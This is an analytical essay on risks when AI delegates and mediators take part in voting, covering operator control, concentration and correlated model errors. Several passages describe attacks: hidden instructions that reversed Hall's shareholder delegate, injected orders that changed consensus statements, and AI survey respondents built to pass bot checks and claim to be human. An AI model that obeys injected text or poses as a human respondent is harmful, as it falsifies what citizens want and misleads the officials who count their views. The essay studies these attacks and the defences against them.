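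In each of these cases, though, people could see that something had gone wrong. Reputation deters an operator only if the expected loss from discovery is greater than the gain. Suppose a housing bill is worth €50 million to a builders' association that runs delegates, and there is a 5% chance of anyone proving that it tampered with the order of votes. The scandal would have to cost the association more than €1 billion to make tampering unprofitable, and few local operators have that much to lose.

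Reputation also works less well when users aren't the ones paying. Erikson points out that OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and that advertising could bring sponsored political content into a chatbot's answers. An operator that sells advertising has to please its advertisers as well as its users. Users who share an operator's politics might also welcome a delegate that leans their way, even on questions where they would have voted differently after reading the bill.

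On 14 July 2025, two days after xAI apologised for Grok's praise of Hitler, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Officials had probably agreed most of it before the scandal, and three rival AI companies received similar contracts, so the timing doesn't prove that reputation is irrelevant. But the scandal evidently didn't make this very large customer withdraw.

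## How outsiders can manipulate the system

A campaign for taller buildings can write text that the tenant's delegate has to read, starting with the housing bill itself, even though it can't edit the delegate's prompt or choose the rule that counts the delegate's vote. A mediator likewise has to read whatever the participants submit. As Gudiño-Rosero points out, an operator can protect a model's training and settings by limiting who has access to them. The text box has to stay open, because the system exists to collect what citizens write.

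Lobbyists have always tailored their writing to the people who make decisions, so some of this exposure is old. Language models add a new weakness because they receive their instructions and the material they should assess as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. If a resident wrote to the council telling the clerk to ignore all the other letters, the clerk would probably not obey, but a language model processing the same letter might.

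This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Outsiders can also invent participants, so that the system counts opinions nobody holds. Or they can plant material on the web, where developers gather training data and where delegates search for information. Injection and invented participants mostly falsify what the system reports, while planted material can also change what citizens believe.

### One hostile participant in a group of five

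Gudiño-Rosero and three co-authors tested prompt injection using opinions that British participants wrote in 2023 for the Habermas Machine study. They tested attacks on 62 of 301 questions that began with "Should", such as whether the government should introduce a universal basic income. Seven small language models, from developers including Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, wrote a consensus statement from the opinions of each group of about five participants. The researchers then replaced one participant's opinion with an attack and had the model write the statement again.

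People could have read and understood all of these attacks. Some gave the model orders or insisted that the group could never agree. Others relied on emotional appeals, invented experts or made-up statistics.

A classifier sorted each statement according to whether it agreed with the proposal, disagreed with it or was ambiguous. The researchers then calculated a misalignment rate, the share of pairs in which the attacked statement fell into a different category from the original:

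$$MR = 1-\frac{n_{\text{agree}}+n_{\text{disagree}}+n_{\text{ambiguous}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and each $n$ is the number that stayed in that category. To reduce the influence of the models' ordinary mistakes, the researchers used only the 35,521 pairs in which the original statement matched the group's majority view.

Attacks in favour of the proposal moved 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing ones to agreement. Attacks against it moved only 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones to disagreement. The most effective attacks gave orders or claimed that agreement was impossible, while emotional appeals, false authority and invented statistics were less effective. A lobbyist writing to a human official would probably expect the opposite. The pattern suggests that the models often treated the attack as an instruction, whether or not it contained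 a good argument.

The 79.2% figure probably overstates the attacks' effect, because the models' statements were already unreliable. Without any attack, 63% of LLaMA's statements and 56% of GPT-4.1 Nano's missed the group's majority view, and the researchers excluded those cases. A model that matches the majority less than half the time might well change its answer when it rewrites the statement, whatever the new text contains. Replacing an opinion with something harmless would show how often this happens. But this instability can't explain the whole effect, since orders worked better than emotional appeals.

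The test also left out the later stages of the Habermas Machine, in which participants see the statement and criticise it. Four people who had opposed a proposal would surely notice if the statement endorsed it. The results are therefore more relevant to a mediator that reports directly to a government than to one whose participants check its work.

The researchers also used a language model to infer each party's positions from its 2024 manifesto, then examined which parties would have benefited from the attacks. In nearly every model, attacks that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, changed more statements than attacks that favoured those of left-wing parties that mostly support independence, such as the Scottish National Party. The cause is unclear. The parties take positions on different questions, so the gap may reflect the questions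 more than any political leaning in the models. Still, if such a gap held in practice, the contest would be unfair even if every party had the same ability to attack.

### Why close questions are the most exposed

The study classed a group as ambiguous when it was evenly split, when neither side had a majority, or when most members took no clear position. If two of the tenant's neighbours support six-storey housing, two oppose it and one is unsure, the correct statement would say that the group is divided. If an attack makes the model endorse the housing instead, its statement still agrees with two of the opinions it read. In a group with four opponents, the same endorsement would contradict nearly every opinion. Gudiño-Rosero similarly explains that a balanced group gives the model only a weak majority signal.

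Ordinary votes are also easiest to overturn when they are close, but a dishonest voter has only one vote. In a group of five, one person who switches sides can overturn a 3–2 result but not a 4–1 result. Prompt injection isn't limited to one vote, because the attacker is trying to control the model that reports everyone's views. An attacker could also use opinion polls to find which questions are close enough to be worth attacking.

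### A defence that taught the model to count

Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors built a three-layer defence and tested it on one of the seven models, LLaMA 3.1 8B. In the first layer, a separate language model checked each opinion for hidden or open instructions and replaced any it found with a deletion notice. It caught 99.3% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, but the misalignment rate fell only from 57.9% to 47.7%. Since few attacks reached LLaMA, they can't have caused most of the remaining misalignment. The more likely cause is LLaMA's tendency to miss the majority view even when nobody interferes.

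The next layer replaced each remaining opinion with a label for its position and a short list of reasons, which lowered the rate to 41.6%. Finally, the researchers trained the model to list everyone's position and work out the majority before writing anything. This training lowered the rate to 20.2% and accounted for more than half of the total improvement. Giving the model a calculator instead lowered the rate to 29.6%, and two existing defences that adapt a model to resist injected text left it at 46% to 47%.

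The defence also changed the position of about 15% of statements in discussions that nobody had attacked. Suppose attackers target 50 of 1,000 discussions. On the study's figures, the defence would reduce the number of altered statements in those 50 from about 29 to 10, but it would alter about 143 statements in the other 950. It would reduce the total number of altered statements only if attackers targeted more than about 28% of discussions. This calculation treats every change as equally harmful, but some changes may correct the original model's mistakes, and attackers would choose the discussions that matter most. Still, adding a defence doesn't necessarily make the overall result more accurate.

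Filtering opinions also creates a way to exclude people. The checker's rules forbid participants to mention AI, yet the dataset includes a question about restricting algorithms in hiring, which would be hard to answer properly without breaking the rule. The checker made no mistakes with genuine opinions, which is reassuring, but neither the participants nor the attackers were trying to evade it. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write text to evade it. He suggests letting participants choose among summaries before the system combines them, or writing statements for small local groups first, so that one attack affects fewer people.

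### Andrew Hall's delegate

A single proposal can mislead a delegate in much the same way. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes how Andrew Hall, the political scientist who built the shareholder delegate, reversed its advice. It had faithfully recommended a vote against the Microsoft human-rights proposal until he added text that a person couldn't see but the model could read. The text combined an instruction with false claims that major investors backed the proposal. The delegate then recommended voting for it.

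Hall says he found this attack in about ten minutes, but it is one researcher's demonstration and he gives no success rate. In his experience, current models often notice hidden text and warn the user, although they sometimes still follow it. He attributes the reversal to the false claims, but his test can't separate their effect from that of the hidden instruction. The hidden instruction would not affect a human shareholder, though a false claim about who supports a proposal might mislead her too.

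His second system, which matched the advisory firm ISS over 90% of the time, was harder to manipulate. Most of the rewordings that swayed an uninstructed model had much less effect on it. But Hall reversed its advice on a proposal asking Disney for figures on its diversity programmes by adding a section that presented the subject as a priority for investors. This time the added text was visible, though he concedes that it would look odd in a real shareholder proposal.

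Detailed instructions seem to have made the system harder to manipulate, although it was still sensitive to how Hall worded them. For the tenant, a delegate given specific principles about housing would probably be safer than one told only that she dislikes high rents. She would still need to test whether describing her principles slightly differently changed its votes.

Gudiño-Rosero cites evidence that academics have already hidden statements in their papers to influence reviews written by language models.

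### Proposals written for AI readers

A campaign may be able to influence AI models openly, through the wording of a ballot measure. In Free Systems, Hall imagines a 2028 California election in which 40% of voters use some AI help. The drafters of a housing measure test its wording on the main language models and keep the phrases that make the models describe it as good for housing. Hall compares this to writing websites for search engines instead of readers. The scenario is speculative, and he doesn't cite a real measure drafted this way.

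Voters already face something similar. Campaigns pay to test titles and slogans, and a measure called the "Affordable Homes Act" may require very few affordable homes. A delegate could protect voters from misleading titles because it can read the whole measure, while many people read only the title. How much it protects them depends on whether it bases its advice on what the measure requires or on the measure's title and stated purpose.

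Drafters can test their wording on the same model that will advise voters. A focus group of a dozen people gives only a rough idea of how a city will react. With a language model, a campaign could try 200 drafts on 500 invented voter profiles. If each answer cost one cent, all 100,000 would cost $1,000. Miyazaki and Hall's week-long test in Japan was more than a third of that size, so tests on this scale are practical. One successful phrase could also sway every delegate that runs on the same model.

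It is harder to say whether this counts as manipulation. Everyone can read the bill, and drafters are entitled to choose words that help their case. But the tenant can't tell that the drafters chose a phrase for its effect on her delegate, and she might trust the advice less if she knew. Hall proposes that AI companies warn users when small changes of wording would reverse a recommendation. A delegate could do this by rewriting the bill in several neutral ways and, if the versions lead to different votes, asking its owner to decide how to vote. The same check would help against misleading bills written without AI in mind.

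### Participants who don't exist

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging extra for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021). According to WNKY's *NY AG*, a broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments.

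These 8.5 million comments used real people's names and details without their consent, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. The three firms that produced the industry's fake comments agreed to pay $4.4 million. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. An attacker doesn't need to be well funded. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments.

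Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) notes that agencies must take public comments into account. But agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments, so a million copies of one argument should count no more than one. Delegates that vote are more exposed to fake participants because the system counts each vote. If 400 of 1,000 citizens support a housing bill and 600 oppose it, someone who registers 201 invented supporters can pass it by 601 votes to 600.

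Investigators caught the FCC fakes because they were relatively crude. Schneier on Security (2021) warned that AI could produce genuine-looking comments in similar numbers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI survey respondent that keeps a consistent age, income, education and set of earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. When asked to reveal whether it was human, it always gave the human answer. Its accuracy on state capitals rose with its invented education, from 30% for people who hadn't finished high school to 95.5% for those with postgraduate degrees. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct such respondents to bias a poll.

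Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstated the case and conflated distinct risks, although one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The best evidence on how often AI agents answer online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on people who answered in person, then used the five most effective on seven platforms. Only 2.4% of the verified humans failed any of the five. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not reliably different from the human rate, to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These figures may include people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so they aren't a count of fully automated respondents.

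The flagged responses also affected the survey results. People and agents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more acceptable than those who passed did. On the worst platform, removing the flagged responses lowered the average rating from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer reliably different from the in-person group's. One of the effective tests was a harmless prompt injection, an instruction that only an AI agent could read.

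Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could evade detection. Their tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen the survey, but an agent whose designer knew the tests in advance escaped detection completely. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned only $1. The researchers reasonably conclude that survey cheats couldn't make money this way, but a political campaign wouldn't need to. At that price, the 201 invented supporters in the housing example would cost about $1,250, plus the work of designing the agent. The attacker would also have to get them past any identity checks at registration, which are probably a stronger barrier than the running cost.

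Checking people's identities can't establish who wrote their answers. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have submitted a chatbot's answer as their own. If residents did the same in a city consultation, the city might be reading the chatbot's opinions even though every respondent was a real resident.

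### Swarms and planted material

Fake online personas can influence people before a vote is called. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which one actor controls thousands of AI personas that remember their conversations, adapt to each online community and learn which messages work. When many apparently unrelated people express the same opinion, others take it for the majority view and may adopt it. An AI delegate that judges residents' views from online discussion could make the same mistake about what the majority thinks.

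Schroeder and colleagues warn about where the technology is heading, but they report no experiment with such a swarm. They also acknowledge that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, where 1% of users saw 70% of the content. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour and blunt messages, which they expect AI to remove. That is plausible, but better messages still have to reach people who aren't already convinced.

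Swarms could also affect delegates that never read their posts. Developers train language models on text from the web, so fabricated discussion can end up in the training data, and a later model may repeat its claims as common knowledge. Schroeder and colleagues call this contamination. If many posts falsely claimed that six-storey housing always raises nearby rents, the tenant's next delegate might repeat the claim without citing a source she could check, and she would have little chance of tracing it back to the posts.

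Planting material in search results works faster than getting it into training data, because a delegate can find a new page the same day. A campaign could publish twenty websites this week without having to hope that a model is retrained before next month's referendum. The pages could contain false claims, or instructions for any model that retrieves them. Gudiño-Rosero notes that researchers already worry about instructions hidden in retrieved documents. There is little evidence on how well this would work against political delegates. In the Japanese study, party pages were mistaken for journalism, which suggests that planted pages could be too, but nobody had planted those pages to deceive a model.

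Parties and lobbyists have long paid for reports and articles in the hope that journalists will repeat them. This is ordinary advocacy as long as readers can tell who is behind it. Websites that pose as independent local newspapers are deceptive whether a person or a model reads them. An AI delegate makes the deception harder to spot, because the person it represents may see only a summary that doesn't name the website.

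### When real citizens misstate their views

Real citizens can also manipulate a vote by lying about what they want. Suppose nine neighbours are choosing between keeping the current height limits, allowing four storeys citywide, and allowing six storeys near stations. Each neighbour's delegate names one option, the most popular option wins, and a tie keeps the current limits. Four neighbours want the current limits and four want six storeys. The ninth, the tenant's friend, prefers four storeys, then six, then the current limits.

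| What the friend tells her delegate | Current limits | Four storeys | Six storeys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 4 | 1 | 4 | Current limits |
| That six storeys is her favourite | 4 | 0 | 5 | Six storeys |

Telling the truth gives her the worst outcome, and lying gives her the second best. A different voting rule might remove this opportunity, but it would create others. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Let $f$ be a rule that picks a winner from everyone's rankings, $R_i$ one voter's true ranking, $R_i'$ any false one and $R_{-i}$ the rankings that everyone else reports. The rule is strategy-proof if every voter always likes

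$$f(R_i,R_{-i}) \quad\text{at least as much as}\quad f(R_i',R_{-i}).$$

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that don't use chance, let voters rank the options in any order, and allow at least three options to win. The only such rule that is strategy-proof is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. Habermolt's voting method therefore can't prevent strategic lying, even though it removes the power to choose the order of votes. Gibbard's own version also covers procedures in which people submit written opinions. Unless one person decides alone, the best thing to write sometimes depends on what others write. An AI mediator that uses no randomness can't avoid this problem by collecting essays instead of rankings.

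The theorem doesn't show that lying often helps, or that people will know when it does. It also has exceptions, such as majority rule with only two options, where a voter gains nothing by lying. The same is true when the options fall along a line, everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite, and the system picks the middle answer. Suppose five residents want height limits of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 storeys. The middle answer is 4 and the average is 5. If the last resident claims to want 30, the middle answer stays at 4 but the average rises to 9. A mediator that balances opinions by something like averaging would therefore give her a result closer to the 10 storeys she wants.

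People already vote tactically, and most democracies accept it as a voter's right. Voting tactically is usually difficult because a voter has to guess how everyone else will vote. A delegate could estimate the other votes and work out which false preferences would help its owner most. Delegates could also gain by bargaining hard, as the less cooperative agents did in the budget simulations by Anthis and colleagues. Citizens with better delegates could gain an advantage even if everyone had one vote.

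Widespread strategic lying would also make the system's reports less useful. The friend's delegate falsely tells the council that six storeys is the first choice of five of the nine neighbours. An auditor who knew the friend's real views would see a misreport and might blame the operator or an attacker, even though the delegate did what she asked.

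## When few actors control many delegates

Concentration of control is the degree to which a few actors can change the output of many citizens' delegates at once. The most useful measure of it is the number of votes a single decision could change. A citizen who lies to her own delegate changes one vote, while a company that retrains the model behind two million delegates may change many thousands without asking any of the citizens affected.

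Market share is a poor substitute for this measure. A company that sold half of all delegates could control very little if each one ran on its owner's computer, followed instructions the owner had written and installed updates only with the owner's approval. A company could also control a great deal without selling any delegates, by supplying the model that everyone else's run on. Nor does agreement among delegates show that an operator controls them, since two million delegates may vote yes because their owners want them to. Bias is also different from control. The Japanese models' tilt towards the Communist Party was apparently unplanned, which suggests that a bias can exist without anyone controlling it, and an operator able to rewrite every delegate's instructions may still leave them fair.

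### Personal delegates with shared parts

Apart from the tenant's profile and settings, which may make her delegate feel like hers alone, most of its parts also serve everybody else.

Delegates run on specialised chips, usually in a cloud company's data centres. That company could cut off every delegate it hosts on the day of a vote. Changing a delegate's vote would be harder, because the company would have to tamper with a customer's software. The developer of the base model, the general-purpose language model on which other companies build their products, has more direct control. One round of training can alter how every delegate built on the model interprets a housing bill, whatever its brand. The company that makes the application usually controls the profile, the system prompt and the settings for consulting the owner, and it can change them for all its users at once, as the Grok episodes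 showed.

Even if every citizen built her own delegate, somebody would still have to check that each delegate belongs to a real voter, and somebody would have to count the votes. Competition can't remove this concentration of control, because a vote needs one agreed register and one agreed result. Ordinary elections are centralized in the same way, but observers from rival parties can watch officials count paper ballots. A register of software delegates would need some equivalent safeguard.

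Ten million delegates could have ten million profiles but only fifty brands, four base models and one register. Whether the system counts as concentrated depends on which of these layers is considered, and one company may own several of them. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* lists the concentration of power in a few companies or countries among ten priority risks from AI. It also warns that governments that lack technical skills tend to buy their tools for consulting citizens, and can then become locked in to the supplier.

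### Reversing a vote of ten million

Suppose 10 million people vote on a measure and 51% favour it, so an accurate count would be 5.1 million to 4.9 million. Four million of them vote through delegates, and one provider serves two million of those four million. If the provider changes 100,001 of its votes from yes to no, about 5% of the votes it handles, the measure fails by 4,999,999 to 5,000,001. If its users are typical, 1.02 million of them support the measure, so the provider would have to misreport about one supporter in ten.

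If the four million delegates were divided equally among ten providers with separate models, one provider acting alone would have to change a quarter of its delegates' votes, or nearly half of its supporters', and people would be much more likely to notice. But if all ten build on the same base model, its developer can reach all four million delegates and needs to change only 2.5% of their votes.

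| Arrangement | Delegates one decision reaches | Share of them to change | Share of their yes votes to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider with half the delegates | 2,000,000 | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| One of ten equal providers, separate models | 400,000 | 25.0% | 49.0% |
| Ten equal providers, one base model | 4,000,000 | 2.5% | 4.9% |

Ten competing brands on one model can therefore be more concentrated than a market in which one firm has half the customers. If $N$ people vote, a share $s$ of them support the measure, and one decision reaches $D$ delegates, the share that must change is slightly more than

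$$q=\frac{N\left(s-\tfrac12\right)}{D}$$

A provider's ability to change a result depends as much on the margin of the vote as on how many delegates it runs. If a proposal had 50.1% support, the provider with two million delegates would need to change the votes of only 0.5% of them to eliminate the majority. At 55% support, it would need to change 25%.

A base-model developer has less precise control than one might infer from these figures. It usually doesn't see the profiles or know how each application words its questions, and a careful application company would test a new version before adopting it. But shifting 2.5% of votes on one subject doesn't require targeting individuals, since a slightly less favourable reading of housing bills might be enough.

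Errors could also easily hide a change of 5%, since the best model in the Brazilian experiment got about 23% of choices wrong. Suppose the provider with two million delegates gets 400,000 votes wrong, and everyone else's votes are accurate. If 250,001 of the errors affect supporters and 149,999 affect opponents, the provider's average accuracy is 80%, and the measure fails by four votes.

An operator could also reverse the result without falsifying a vote by causing 200,001 supporters' delegates to abstain, perhaps by asking owners for a confirmation that many wouldn't send. An outage that stopped all two million delegates from voting would by itself defeat the measure if more than 55% of their owners supported it and overall support was still 51%. If the owners were typical voters, the measure would still pass.

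All of this assumes that delegates cast binding votes. If delegates only gave advice, and one supporter in five followed advice to vote no, the provider would have to give that advice to about half a million supporters, roughly half of those it serves. Advisory delegates therefore give the provider considerably less power over a single vote.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

People who trust large numbers of imperfect voters often appeal to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right two times in three, the majority is right 88% of the time in a group of 11 and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 101.

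A housing bill may have no correct answer, but there is a fact about whether each delegate has represented its owner accurately, so the same reasoning applies to delegates' errors. It depends on their being independent. If $n$ delegates each make an error with probability $e$, the same for both sides, and any two of their votes have a correlation of $\rho$ once the owners' views are fixed, the typical size of the chance swing in the yes vote is

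$$\sigma=\sqrt{n\,e(1-e)\,[\,1+(n-1)\rho\,]}$$

For two million independent delegates that are wrong 20% of the time, this is about 570 votes, far too few to matter here. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.01, it is about 80,000. If such swings follow a bell curve, a shared error would then defeat the measure about one time in eight, without anyone intending it. Adding more delegates wouldn't help, because at that correlation even a million average out errors only as well as about 100 independent ones.

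Choosing delegates who are more accurate on average doesn't solve this problem. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies people who hand over their votes before a public event, such as an audit or a misleading report, that makes some voters more reliable and others less. It proves that choosing representatives by their average reliability can make the group's decisions worse. Suppose ordinary citizens are right 60% of the time every week, while delegates are right 95% of the time in a normal week and 35% in a week when a misleading report circulates. If normal and misleading weeks are equally common, the delegates' average is 65%. A large electorate voting for itself would nearly always reach the right answer, but one voting through these delegates would be wrong in almost every misleading week.

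Some correlation is tolerable, and human voters also have plenty of it because they watch the same news. Gilbert and colleagues cite work by Pivato showing that large groups can still be reliable if the average dependence between voters becomes small enough as the group grows. Voters influenced mainly by their own families and neighbours might meet that condition. If a fixed share of the electorate used one model, the condition probably wouldn't be met, because each new user would depend on the same source as all the others.

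### How alike different models are

The best evidence is that competing models make related mistakes, so spreading citizens among them would solve less of the problem than if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice exam questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that shared knowledge wouldn't count as similarity. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

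Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Most citizens would presumably want an accurate delegate, so delegates from different companies may still make similar errors. Different brand names can also hide a connection. A model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A regulator who counted these as two independent suppliers would probably be mistaken.

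Newer models still seem to have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models answering a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may reflect weaker models outvoting the best one. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the majority often outvoted a correct minority. A citizen who consulted several delegates and followed the majority would get less protection than she might expect.

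Exam questions aren't political opinions, and a tempting wrong answer might fool people as well as models. In an older test, reported in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, but they all chose the same wrong answer to only one. Kim and colleagues do cite a direct comparison with people, a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

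The political evidence is thinner and more mixed. On Habermolt, opinions from agents that users ran themselves were just as similar to one another as those from agents on the site. In Japan, all five models, from three companies, recommended the Communists more often when voters opposed constitutional change. Yet the same models differed greatly in how often they declined to recommend anyone. Using several models would therefore provide some protection against errors specific to one model, but much less against errors from shared training data or sources.

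### When people delegated to people

Some organisations have already let a few representatives accumulate many votes. In liquid democracy, each member can vote directly or pass the vote to another member, who can pass it on. Germany's Pirate Party used this system online to find out what its members wanted. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analyses the system's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users and 499,009 votes.

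Most members held only their own vote, while a few "super-voters" held a great many, and the inequality grew over time. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia repeat a report in Der Spiegel that one member, a linguistics professor, held so many votes that his vote "was like a decree". Members don't seem to have chosen delegates mainly for shared opinions. On earlier proposals, delegates had voted the same way as the people who later chose them 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random members.

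Although power was concentrated, removing the delegated votes would have left 84.9% of outcomes unchanged. On average, powerful members reversed the result in only about a third of the cases where they could have. Kling and colleagues suggest that members chose their delegates responsibly, and that delegates held back because their votes were public and anyone could withdraw a delegation at once. They also warn that there is no reason to assume this restraint will last. Removing the delegated votes also can't show how the members who delegated would have voted themselves.

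Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, in *Liquid Democracy*, show that delegation can do harm even when everybody behaves well. In their model, the question put to voters has a correct answer, and people delegate only to someone more likely to know it. Suppose one voter is right with probability 4/5 and everyone else with probability 2/3. If everyone votes directly, a large group is almost certain to be right. If everyone delegates to the best-informed voter, the group is right with probability only 4/5, because the result depends on one person's judgement instead of many independent ones.

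They prove a general version of this result. A delegation method is local if each person decides whether to delegate by looking only at her own acquaintances and at which of them are better informed. No local method can substantially improve decisions in some large groups without substantially harming them in others, because nobody can see how many others have chosen the same delegate. The tenant is in a similar position when she picks the most accurate AI delegate on the market. Her choice may be sensible for her, but if everyone makes it, one model's errors can decide the vote.

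As a remedy, Kahng and colleagues analyse a cap on how many votes any delegate may hold, which requires some central coordination. They prove that a cap that grows slowly with the electorate avoids the harm, given mild assumptions about how well informed people are. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) gives more permissive conditions. Delegation is safe if it raises average competence by enough and the largest delegate's votes grow more slowly than the electorate. A provider that always serves a fifth of the electorate fails the second condition if one treats all its delegates as a single voter.

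That "if" matters because two million personalised delegates don't cast two million identical votes. The provider resembles a super-voter only to the extent that its own decisions, rather than its users' views, determine how the delegates vote. These theorems therefore point to a risk from the behaviour that delegates share, but they can't be used to determine how much of their behaviour is shared.

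Low turnout is a further complication in online organisations. Hall's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, published by an investment firm he advises, summarises his study with Sho Miyazaki of 18 DAOs, with over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals between 2021 and 2023. Holders delegated only about 17% of voting power, and much of that went to a few popular delegates. Even the most powerful delegates held a fairly small fraction of all voting tokens, but they held a much larger share of the votes cast because many token holders never voted.

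The human delegates in these organisations took part in only 33% of votes on average, but an AI delegate could take part in all of them. In a city of 100,000 eligible voters, suppose 10,000 use one provider's delegates, which always vote, and 15% of the others turn out. The provider's delegates then cast 43% of the votes, although only a tenth of eligible voters use them. If the delegates follow their users' wishes, this increases participation. It also means that a provider could become powerful in local politics long before it had many customers.

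### Two firms and the votes of shareholders

Shareholder voting has a longer record of a few advisers serving many voters. ISS and Glass Lewis became dominant even though no one forced investors to use them. Shu explains in *The proxy advisory industry* that most investors don't care enough to study each company, while an adviser can do the research once and sell it to all of them. The same economics would favour a few large providers of AI delegates. Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026) notes that ISS alone has more than 3,000 clients. It reports that concern is greatest about smaller investment firms, which may rely almost entirely on the advisers for their decisions.

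Researchers disagree about how much the advice changes votes. Brav, Cain and Zytnick, cited in Larcker and Tayan (2024), found that institutional investors' support for a proposal differed by 51% depending on whether ISS opposed it, compared with 2% for individual investors. But ISS presumably opposes many proposals that institutions would dislike anyway, so its advice can't account for the whole 51%.

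Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, avoided this problem by using a cutoff in ISS's guidelines. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were presumably similar, but ISS was more likely to oppose those on one side. Its opposition reduced support for executive pay by 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011. This is the most convincing estimate, but it covers only executive pay votes in those two years at companies near the cutoff. Choi, Fisch and Kahan, in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, put the effect at only 6% to 10% of votes after accounting for other facts that investors care about. They also found that ISS influences votes largely by gathering information its clients consider important, which is a legitimate service.

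Even the lowest estimate is large compared with many winning margins. In the example of ten million voters, moving slightly more than 1% of all votes was enough to reverse the result. Clients were also free to reject ISS's advice, so a few advisers can substantially affect results without casting votes themselves.

Concentration also made the advisers an easy target for politicians. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order accusing the two firms of using their power to promote diversity and environmental goals, according to K&L Gates' *Proxy Wars* (2026). The order told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, to review its rules on such advice and consider tighter ones. Florida's attorney general had sued both firms the previous month, and Mondaq's *Key Issues For Companies And Activist Investors* reports that standard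 recommendations for all clients are being phased out. A government that wanted to change how thousands of investors voted had to pressure only two companies, and it could pressure the makers of two popular base models in the same way.

In-house AI systems such as JPMorgan's might reduce this concentration, since each asset manager could write its own instructions. But Free Systems also considers the possibility of an "algorithmic oligopoly" in which three AI systems control 80% of shareholder votes five years from now. Even thirty systems could be less independent than they appear, because asset managers that left ISS for their own tools might all use the same underlying model.

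### The argument from domination

So far the worry has been that someone will misuse control over delegates. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to object even if nobody ever does. On his account, a person is free only if no one else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because she depends on his goodwill. Pettit calls this condition domination. Applied to delegates, the argument has four steps:

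1. An operator can change how a citizen's delegate votes without her agreement.
2. Neither she nor anyone acting for her can reliably detect, prevent or punish the change.
3. Whoever has such unchecked power over another person's choices dominates her, even without using it.
4. Domination is wrong in itself, so the operator's position wrongs her even while her delegate votes exactly as she wishes.

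A hobbyist who ran a delegate for one friend could satisfy all four steps, so the argument doesn't depend on concentration. Concentration makes the wrong more serious because it extends the wrong to people who never used a delegate. The hobbyist has power over only one vote, while the operator of two million delegates may have power over the result, and so over the six million people in the example who cast their own votes.

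The first premise holds for any operator that can edit the instructions its delegates follow. Whether the second holds depends on circumstances. Misreporting that leaves average accuracy unchanged is hard to detect, but inspections and legal penalties could make it riskier, and Pettit doesn't object to power that the people subject to it can effectively control. A critic could object to the third premise that any sufficiently large group of neighbours could gang up on the tenant, so by this standard everyone is always dominated. The best reply is that domination comes in degrees, and an operator that only has to edit a file dominates more than neighbours who would have to organise openly and risk arrest.

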